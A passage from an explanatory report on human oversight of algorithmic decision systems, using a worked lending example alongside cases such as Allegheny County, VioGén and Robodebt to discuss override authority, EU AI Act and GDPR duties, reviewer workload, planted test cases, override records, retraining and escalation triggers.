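The settings also differ in whether overrides can change the total number of harsh decisions. Allegheny County investigates about as many reports as its staff can handle, and its overall investigation rate stayed at around 45% after it adopted the tool. Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy. In both places, choosing one person usually means leaving out another, so people have to compare cases. A Kentucky judge, however, can require money bail from as many defendants as she likes. A fixed total may make it harder for caution to turn into harsher treatment of a whole group, though the settings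 differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The rules can also make overrides easier in one direction than the other. In Allegheny County, a worker needed approval to drop a case labelled mandatory, but not to investigate a family with a low score. This may be one reason workers corrected low scores more reliably than high ones, along with the fear of leaving a child in danger. The lender could do the opposite and let any reviewer reverse a refusal, but require a second person's agreement to reverse an approval. This would make it harder for a biased reviewer to take loans away from group B. She could still favour group A by reversing more of its refusals, so the lender would have to compare each reviewer's reversals in both groups.

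## Authority, law and working conditions for operators

Employers usually decide who may override a system and in which direction. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case. The law is beginning to limit employers' choices, but several of the most detailed rules do not apply yet.

### Two separate powers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Point (d) adds the power to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.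 Point (e) adds the power to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Point (d) concerns an output, while point (e) concerns the system. The lender's reviewer relies on (d) when she approves an applicant whom the model would refuse, while the system continues processing the other 999 applications. She could not do this if the provider supplied only a stop button. A temporary rule that holds every refusal of people with several part-time jobs could fit either point, because it sets aside a class of outputs and also changes how the system operates. The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a purely advisory tool needs no elaborate stopping procedure.

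Article 14 requires the provider to make overrides possible, but the deployer decides whether anyone may use them. Article 26(2), quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". A lender that bought software with an override button but forbade its reviewers to press it would therefore breach Article 26, even if the software met Article 14.

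Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant and representative input data where they control it, monitor the system, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty limits how long a lender can keep correcting a discriminatory system case by case.

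The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and does not specify how much time a reviewer needs or how many files she may handle. In the legal article *Better Together?* (not the child protection experiment of the same title in the previous section), Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give the lack of organisational provisions as one reason the Act only partly supports fairness through oversight.

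### When the duties begin

A lender does not yet have to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. The EU had planned to apply them to lending and hiring systems from August 2026, but it changed the timetable a few days before that date. The amended *Article 113* sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I

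Employment and credit assessment belong to the first group, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, and its preamble attributes it to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The same regulation also relaxed the AI literacy duty for AI systems in general. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", rather than ensure that staff have enough of it. Article 26's separate training requirement is more demanding, but the lender's reviewers cannot rely on it until December 2027.

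### Data protection law and human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has consented. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the required level of human involvement is unclear, and that an outsider can rarely prove whether a person really made a decision.

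*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. The EU's Court of Justice considered whether the bank's final decision rested decisively on the score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The lender's reviewers have time to check 240 of its 430 daily refusals, so the other 190 go out without anyone opening the file. Those 190 look like solely automated decisions, and some of the 240 may count as well if reviewers nearly always confirm the refusal. The lender could rely on the exception for contracts, but it would then have to let all applicants, including those whose files no one reviewed, ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

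Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026, provides similar safeguards. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. An applicant therefore has fewer of these rights if a person properly reviewed the refusal than if nobody did. This also gives lenders a reason to call even a hasty review meaningful.

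Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to that kind of labelling in September 2026, writing that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It argued that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. In its *Human review* guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, similarly expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence.

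The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. Its recommendations are not law, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

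British public authorities may also have a duty, under an older case, to check the AI systems they use. In *Tameside* (1977), a minister had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep selective schools, because teachers were threatening not to help choose the pupils. He lost because he had never found out whether the council could choose them without the teachers' help. Huq argues that the duty to make reasonable inquiries should extend to AI systems that officials rely on. An authority would then need to know whether a system is suitable and reliable, in addition to knowing the facts of the individual case. The standard is lenient, since a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The duty applies to public bodies but not to private lenders.

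The United States has no general federal right to human review of an automated decision, and state laws vary. The Social Science Research Council overview *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes two laws passed in 2025. Virginia requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Kentucky makes human review of public sector decisions depend on the risk or the type of use. The overview treats both as examples of the most minimal kind of human-in-the-loop law. A law that requires only involvement could allow an official to sign whatever the system recommends.

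### Whose standard of fairness applies

A reviewer with full authority still has to know what counts as unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. An employer uses it on ten men and ten women, and it selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised level. The operator might still consider the result fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

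The lender could face the reverse problem. Group B's approval rate of 50% is 83% of group A's 60%, so the system would pass the same test. But in the first section's table, reliable applicants have an 80% chance of approval in group B and a 90% chance in group A. May a reviewer disagree if the provider's documents describe this as acceptable performance?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that she may. Human oversight under Article 14 is supposed to protect fundamental rights, so the operator has to consider EU non-discrimination law and is not bound by the provider's statistics. But this law gives no figure to replace the provider's 80%. Courts have relied less on statistics than on context and their own intuition. The AI Act does not supply a figure either. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi count only five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and find no definition outside the preamble.

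A reviewer can rarely tell from a file whether a system's rule is lawful. Under EU law, a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The lender's system approves only 20% of people with several part-time jobs, who make up 20% of applicants in group B and about 3% in group A. To defend this, the lender would probably need evidence that such applicants repay less often and that it could not assess them more fairly.

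Its lawyers and analysts should settle that question and give the reviewers a written instruction. Otherwise four reviewers may apply four different standards, and an applicant's chances will depend on which reviewer opens her file. Reviewers should still be able to challenge the instruction, because they may be the first to see a kind of case that the lawyers and analysts did not consider.

Without an agreed right answer, a court also cannot easily find that a reviewer relied too much on the system, and a single decision rarely reveals automation bias anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine working conditions, such as what the employer told reviewers about automation bias and how quickly they decided, based on time stamps. They also argue that deployers, who control workload and training, should share the provider's duty to make operators aware of automation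 bias, although the Act mentions that duty only for providers.

### How formal authority fails

Advisers in Poland's job centres had the formal power to change the category the profiling system gave a job seeker, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Leaving a wrong category in place was unlikely to attract that scrutiny, though the job seeker could lose support. An outright ban would be hard to reconcile with Article 26, while discouragement would be harder to prove, especially if a manager never put it in writing.

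In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets discouraged staff from correcting debt notices much as a ban would have, because checking a notice took time and could only reduce the number issued. Better targets would not have fixed the scheme, because the method used to produce the notices was unlawful and careful staff would still have been correcting its results one at a time.

People who oversee a whole system can lack authority too. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

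Operators may also hold back without being told to. Recruiters and bankers who took part in the experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) later said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before fairness. According to the EDPS, they tended to do so even if the company had only implied those interests. The interviews do not show how they acted at work. Still, a lender that says nothing about fairness should expect many of its reviewers to assume that it cares more about avoiding defaults.

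A high rate of agreement with the system does not show which of these problems, if any, is present. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or its recommendations may usually have been right.

### Written authority and grounds for overriding

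The lender could set out its reviewers' authority in a short written procedure. Much of the evidence for such a procedure comes from organisations that lacked part of it and failed. This is weaker evidence than a trial comparing offices with and without the procedure would provide.

The procedure should list who may override the system, which decisions each person can change alone, and the one person who can overrule them. That person should not have a target for the number of files closed. Any restriction on overrides should be in writing, with a reason, so that managers cannot quietly discourage overrides, as some did in Poland.

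It should also state the grounds for reversing a refusal. The advisers in Poland had no clear guidelines on this, and the JRC's participants asked for some. The studies in the previous section suggest three grounds:

1. The system has misread or missed something in the applicant's records.
2. The reviewer has relevant information that the model did not use, such as five years of steady income from three jobs.
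3. The case belongs to a class in which the lender has confirmed a fault.

The second ground needs the most care because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had extra information and still made worse predictions than the algorithm. The reviewer should therefore write down the fact she relied on and why it bears on repayment, rather than a brief remark such as "seems reliable".

If only overrides need a written reason, a reviewer who is short of time can save a minute by confirming the refusal. The lender could remove this incentive by asking for a one-sentence reason for both overrides and confirmations.

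### Time and protection from penalties

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each file can check 60 refusals in a six-hour day. If a manager raises the target to 90, the reviewer has only four minutes per file, and the easiest way to keep up is to confirm refusals without reading them. The EDPS recommends giving operators enough time for the specific task, because judging whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. It does not set a number of minutes for a loan file, so the lender would have to try several time limits and measure the mistakes reviewers make under each. When time runs out, reviewers should be able to mark a file as unchecked without it counting against their own results.

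The EDPS also holds that operators can act freely only if they do not fear open or hidden consequences for overriding. The lender could easily punish good reviewers by accident. In the earlier example, the reviewers reversed 30 refusals in group B, and 12 of those borrowers (40%) would default. The fair comparison is with everyone the model refused in that group, 80% of whom would have defaulted. A manager who instead compared the reviewers' figure with the 20% default rate among the 150 people in group B whom the model approved might conclude that the reviewers were careless.

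A fairer appraisal would be based on whether the reviewer's reason for an override was sound, given what they knew at the time. It would also count refusals that reviewers wrongly confirmed, as far as the lender can identify them, because otherwise it is always safer for reviewers not to override. When something goes wrong, the EDPS recommends investigating the procedures, alerts and workload before blaming the operator. It compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" often hides poor training or a badly designed cockpit.

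### Training on real failures

Judges and police officers in the Basque Country have used a tool that predicts severe violence between partners. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them uncritically. The EDPS recommends showing operators real cases in which the system was wrong and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of this procedure, but it concerns errors in general, not errors that affect one group.

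The lender could train reviewers on the $4,000 salary that its software read as $400, and on the applicant whose three steady jobs the model treated as unstable. It should mix such cases with sound refusals, or reviewers may learn to object to everything. The training should also tell them which mistake the lender considers worse. The EDPS contrasts a bank that wrongly blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a clinic that misses a cancer, which may kill a patient.

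### When a second reviewer helps

The AI Act requires confirmation by a second person only for matches from high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can block a false match, which makes it less likely to cause harm. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

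The effect is different for loan refusals. Suppose that each reviewer reverses 60% of biased refusals and 10% of sound ones, as before, and that two reviewers make their mistakes independently. The table shows what would happen to group B's 150 refusals, 30 of them biased.

| Arrangement | Biased refusals reversed | Sound refusals reversed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 18 of 30 | 12 of 120 | 150 |
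| A second reviewer must approve each reversal | 11 of 30 | 1 of 120 | 180 |
| A second reviewer rechecks each confirmed refusal and may reverse it | 25 of 30 | 23 of 120 | 270 |
| Two reviewers judge every file and a third settles disagreements | 19 of 30 | 3 of 120 | 336 |

Requiring approval for each reversal leaves 19 biased refusals in place instead of 12. Rechecking confirmed refusals catches more biased refusals but also leads to more bad loans. Only the last arrangement reduces both, but it needs more than the 240 checks the lender can do in a day. The lender could use it for a small share of difficult files.

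The figures are optimistic because real reviewers share training and assumptions, so they tend to miss the same cases.

### Planted cases

The lender can test its procedure by planting invented refusals among the real ones, as airport security does with images of fictional threats. Whether a refusal is biased may have no definite answer, unlike whether a suitcase contains a threat, so the lender should plant only cases on which experienced assessors agree.

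A planted case can test the reviewer's authority as well as her attention. After she reverses it, the lender can check whether a supervisor objected and whether the software recorded the change and would have sent the right letter. If a local manager is discouraging overrides, the reversal might be stopped before the letter stage. Reviewers should know in advance that the queue contains planted cases and that the lender uses the results for training, not to set pay.

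Some reviewers may also cope with the volume by having an AI do the review. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A loan reviewer could likewise paste files into a chatbot and copy its verdict. A planted case would not reveal this if the chatbot got the answer right, so the lender should also occasionally ask reviewers to explain a decision in person.

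## After an override: records, earlier cases, retraining and stopping

An override changes the outcome for one person. If a fault in the system caused the bad recommendation, the fault has probably affected other people too and will continue to until someone fixes it. The lender can trace those people only if it has kept good records.

### What an override record should hold

The lender needs to keep enough detail to reconstruct what the system recommended and why the reviewer disagreed, regardless of what the law requires it to keep. The table uses as its example the applicant with three part-time jobs whose refusal a reviewer reversed.

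| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | Score 0.44, refuse | Measuring the system's own errors and approval rates |
| Model version | Version 12 | Finding everyone whom the same version assessed, and rerunning their cases |
| Data the model used | Three jobs, each marked unstable | Checking whether the fault lies in the data or the model |
| New decision | Approve, with amount and interest rate | Correcting the payments system and any shared credit file |
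| Reason | Same total income every month for five years | Grouping overrides that have the same cause |
| Person | Reviewer 3 | Comparing reviewers and asking for details |
| Time | Opened 2:20, decided 2:26 | Spotting hurried reviews and decisions made after the letter |
| Scope | This case only | Separating single corrections from rules for a whole class |

The reviewer should choose her reason from a short list as well as write a sentence explaining it, because reviewers will describe the same problem in different ways. The lender should also keep this record when a reviewer confirms a refusal. Otherwise it can't calculate what share of refusals its reviewers reverse, or go back to refusals they wrongly confirmed.

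*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which covers AI systems that help develop AI, suggests recording when people discovered a defect and how serious it was. If the lender finds more and more faults after the letters have gone out, its reviewers are probably missing them during the hold window. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a record that runs from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the effects. For a loan, the last entry comes months or years later, when the borrower repays or defaults.

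### What a low override rate means

VioGén, the Spanish domestic violence tool, shows how hard it is to interpret an override rate. A police officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about a case, and the system uses the weighted answers to assign one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman gets. The EDPS credits the figure of 95% agreement between officers and the system to an external audit, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had no access to the ministry's data and could not measure the rate itself.

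The figure therefore predates both the 2019 questionnaire that Eticas examined and the current system, VioGén-2. The police protocol for VioGén-2 took effect in June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

Eticas concludes that officers were treating the score as more than a recommendation, but its report also says that officers could raise a score and never lower it, which weakens that conclusion. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 women and rates 50 of them too low and 50 too high. Officers who raised every score that was too low would leave the other 950 unchanged, so they would follow the system in 95% of cases. Officers who raised 50 scores at random would follow it at the same rate, but would help only two or three of the women whose scores were too low.

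Later violence doesn't prove whether an override was right either. As Eticas points out, the data consist of rearrests and convictions, which miss some violence, and it would be unethical to leave a control group of women without protection. If an officer raises a woman's score and she stays safe, the protection may have worked or she may never have been in danger.

Eticas also cites a report that officers relied on the scores more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This is better evidence of inattention, because a busier officer has no new reason to trust the system, although the cases may also have changed during the pandemic. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports a similar and equally ambiguous figure for RisCanvi, a prisoner assessment tool whose results staff changed in under 5% of cases.

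The lender could face the same problem. In this example, two teams each reverse 10 of 200 refusals:

| | Sound system, careful reviewers | Faulty system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 8 | 6 |
| Sound refusals reversed | 2 | 4 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Planted wrong refusals caught | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Real wrong refusals left standing | 2 | 34 |

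The lender can use planted cases to tell the two teams apart because it knows the right answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for people who review the work of AI agents. Its precedent is a US requirement to test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing its work.

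Review times and reviewers' own impressions are weaker evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with AI agents, separately measures how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed a planted defect. A loan reviewer can spend six minutes on a file, feel confident and still miss the problem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. Somebody therefore has to read a selection of the cases.

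Planted cases test only for faults that the lender has thought of. To find other faults, the lender can give a second reviewer 50 refusals that the first reviewer confirmed, without showing her the recommendation or the first decision. If she catches 60% of wrong refusals and objects to 10% of sound ones, she will disagree with about five of the careful team's decisions and nine or ten of the inattentive team's. That difference is small enough that chance could hide it.

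A more experienced assessor therefore has to settle the disagreements. If he always judges correctly, he will on average uphold fewer than one of her objections to the careful team's decisions and about five to the other team's. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system built this way, in which the first person labels each item without seeing the AI's verdict and a stronger reviewer sees both the label and the verdict when they differ.

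### Finding people the same fault has already harmed

In an earlier example, the lender's reviewers read all 150 refusals in group B each day and missed 12 biased ones. After 20 working days, the reviewers have confirmed 2,400 refusals, including those of 240 people who should have had a loan.

If the lender rechecks a random 240 of those files, it will open about 24 of the affected people's cases and leave the other 216 or so without a remedy. The EDPS raises this objection to sampling in general, because people outside the sample may have no immediate route to redress. The lender can use a sample to estimate how many people a fault has harmed, but it then has to find the rest of them.

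Rereading all 2,400 files would take the four reviewers ten working days, at six minutes per file. It would also produce many new mistakes. With the usual accuracy, they would reverse 144 biased refusals and 216 sound ones, because only one in ten of the remaining refusals is biased. Searching for a particular fault works better:

1. Describe the fault in terms of the stored data, such as "several jobs, each marked unstable".
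2. Find out when it began by running a few old cases through earlier versions of the model.
3. List everyone who matches, in both groups. Include people the system approved, since the fault may have raised their interest rate.
4. Rerun their cases with the fault corrected.
5. Have a reviewer read the files whose outcome changes, then contact those applicants.

Each day the system refuses 64 people who have several jobs, or 1,280 in 20 days. The reviewers will already have approved some of them. If the correction changed the recommendation for 400 of the others, the reviewers could read those files in less than two days. People whose outcome doesn't change may still deserve a second look if the fault affected them in some way that the rerun doesn't capture.

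The lender shouldn't wait for applicants to complain. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting will count against them. Many don't know what the system concluded. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, only 35% of the women interviewed had learned their risk score. If an applicant has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, a new offer won't fully repair the harm, but the lender could pay the difference.

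Outsiders can't start such a search if they don't know a fault occurred. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to disclose the technical incidents in VioGén and VioGén-2.

Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the ministry is also preparing new risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. These will include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Eticas had earlier criticised the algorithm for undervaluing non-physical violence.

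New factors protect women already in the system only once police reassess their cases. In the version Eticas audited, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police in Madrid accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid in 2022. Her husband killed her seven weeks later, before 60 days had passed. An organisation that discovers a dangerous fault should recheck open cases immediately instead of waiting for the next routine review.

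### Retraining on overrides

Overrides look like ideal training data because each one pairs a mistake with a correction. Corrections of fact are the safest to use. If the software misread a salary, the provider can fix the software and add the right figure to the training data, because that figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the applicant.

Reversals based on judgement are less reliable. Of the 150 refusals in group B, the reviewers reverse 12 that were sound and confirm 12 that were biased. If the provider treats all their decisions as correct, 24 of the 150 training examples will be wrong, compared with 30 if it keeps the system's recommendations. The new model will also copy any prejudice that the reviewers share. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study made worse predictions than the algorithm, so retraining it on their overrides could have made its predictions worse.

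Unreviewed cases create a different problem. When the reviewers check all of group B's refusals but only 90 of the 280 in group A, they leave 190 unopened, and about 27 of those applicants would have repaid. If the software stores all 190 as confirmed refusals, the model will be retrained on its own mistakes. The training data will also include reversals for 20% of refusals in group B and only about 5% in group A, mostly because reviewers read fewer of group A's files. The provider should mark unopened cases as unknown and use the randomly chosen checks to estimate how often the model is wrong in each group.

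Repayment records cover only people who got a loan, although they seem more objective. Overrides add some people the system would have refused, but they are not typical of everyone it refused. In group B, 60% of people approved by override repay, while only 20% of everyone the system refused would have. A model trained only on the overrides would greatly overestimate how likely the others are to repay, because reviewers picked people using information the model didn't have. The provider could add that information to its inputs, but the lender would still need to approve some applicants at random to learn about the people its reviewers turn down.

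There is some evidence that better human labels lead to better models. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelled images in contests and received feedback on images with known answers. People tend to miss rare things, but they missed fewer when the feedback images were a balanced mix of rare and common cases. The researchers also asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and corrected these statistically. Models trained on the corrected labels were better at detecting rare cases in new data.

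A lender could likewise ask reviewers how likely each applicant is to repay, and adjust for any reviewer who is consistently too pessimistic. But the lender has far fewer cases with known answers, and the experiment measured detection of rare events, not fairness between groups.

Before switching to a retrained model, the lender should test it on files that the provider did not use for training, including some from people the old fault affected. It should keep any temporary rule protecting those people in place until the new model passes.

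### Ben Green's objection

All this work could help keep a bad system in use. Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms have this effect. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and their overrides often make decisions less accurate or more racially biased. Yet the promise of human review creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the operator. Review after the event also leaves it to the people harmed to seek a remedy.

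Green would therefore improve a flawed algorithm or stop using it. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports Green. For example, the physicians who received only wrong recommendations accepted 42% of them. Green cites an exception, Allegheny County's hotline workers, who noticed some of the tool's wrong scores.

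The best reply is that correction protects people while somebody repairs the system. Gaube and colleagues treat correction and repair as separate layers of oversight. One person changes individual outputs in real time, another retrains or redesigns the system, and a compliance officer can order that retraining. Suppose the lender's repair takes 20 working days. During that time, the reviewers approve 360 people in group B whom the system would have refused unfairly. They also miss 240 other unfair refusals in that group and approve 240 people who won't repay.

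That is probably better than leaving the system alone, but the case for it weakens each week the repair is late, and it fails if the basic method is unlawful, as in Robodebt. Overrides can also make the delay easier to tolerate by improving the final approval rates. The reply to Green therefore works only if the lender sets a date for the repair and decides in advance what it will do if it misses that date.

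### When single corrections are not enough

The lender can respond to a persistent fault in stages. It should choose the trigger for each stage in advance, because people under pressure to keep the system running can easily find a reason to wait. The numbers below are invented starting points.

| Next step | Trigger | What evidence can establish | What the lender has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every refusal in one class for review | Reviewers reverse 10 of 20 refusals that share a feature | Whether chance could explain the pattern | How many false alarms to accept |
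| Move the class to a fallback | More than 240 files, a full day's checks, are waiting two days in a row | Whether the queue is growing | How long applicants can wait |
| Hold all refusals | A blind audit finds 8 wrong refusals among 50 that reviewers confirmed | Whether reviewers are missing more than usual | How many misses are tolerable |
| Stop the system | A confirmed fault does grave harm and nobody can isolate it | Whether the fault exists and whom it can reach | Which harms are grave |

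The first trigger concerns repeat faults. Reviewers normally reverse about 20% of the refusals they read in group B. At that rate, they would reverse 10 or more out of 20 by chance only about once in 400 tries. But if the lender checked 40 features, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A single factual error is enough reason to search without such a test, because software that misreads one salary will probably misread others.

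The lender can check the second trigger mostly by arithmetic, but choosing a response needs care. If it responded to a long queue by assessing the whole class by hand, each file would take twenty minutes instead of six, and the queue would grow faster. The lender would need extra staff or a simple rule that it had already tested.

For the third trigger, the lender has to know what an ordinary audit finds. In the running example, one in ten confirmed refusals is biased and a second reviewer catches 60% of those, so an audit of 50 files would normally find about three. Only about one audit in 100 would find eight or more by chance. If an audit finds that many, the lender can no longer rely on its reviewers to protect people. It could keep sending the 570 daily approvals and hold the 430 refusals, but only for a few days, because 2,150 people would be waiting by the end of a working week.

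A severe error can justify skipping the earlier stages. One fatal mistake may be enough to act on, whereas one slightly high interest rate is not. Even after a fatal mistake, stopping the system may not be the safest response. The Star reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, so switching it off might leave other women less safe. If police found a fault that lowered certain women's scores, they could keep the system running and give all of those women more protection until an officer had reassessed each case.

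The lender's own figures are also a reason not to stop quickly. With manual assessment alone, 904 applicants a day would get no decision, compared with 12 biased refusals in group B that get past the reviewers while the system runs. On these numbers, stopping would do less harm only if a biased refusal were at least 75 times as bad as a delay. This comparison leaves out wrong refusals in group A and the way delays would grow each day. It also depends on the assumption that convenience for other people can outweigh discrimination, which many would reject.

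A missed repair date should also count as a trigger, moving the lender up one stage unless a named manager explains in writing why it shouldn't. The length of the deadline is a judgement, but each day it is extended affects about 12 more people in group B.

Once the provider has repaired the system, the lender can remove the restrictions one at a time. It might start by releasing all refusals except those in the affected class, and keep reviewing that class until reviewers reverse its refusals no more often than others.
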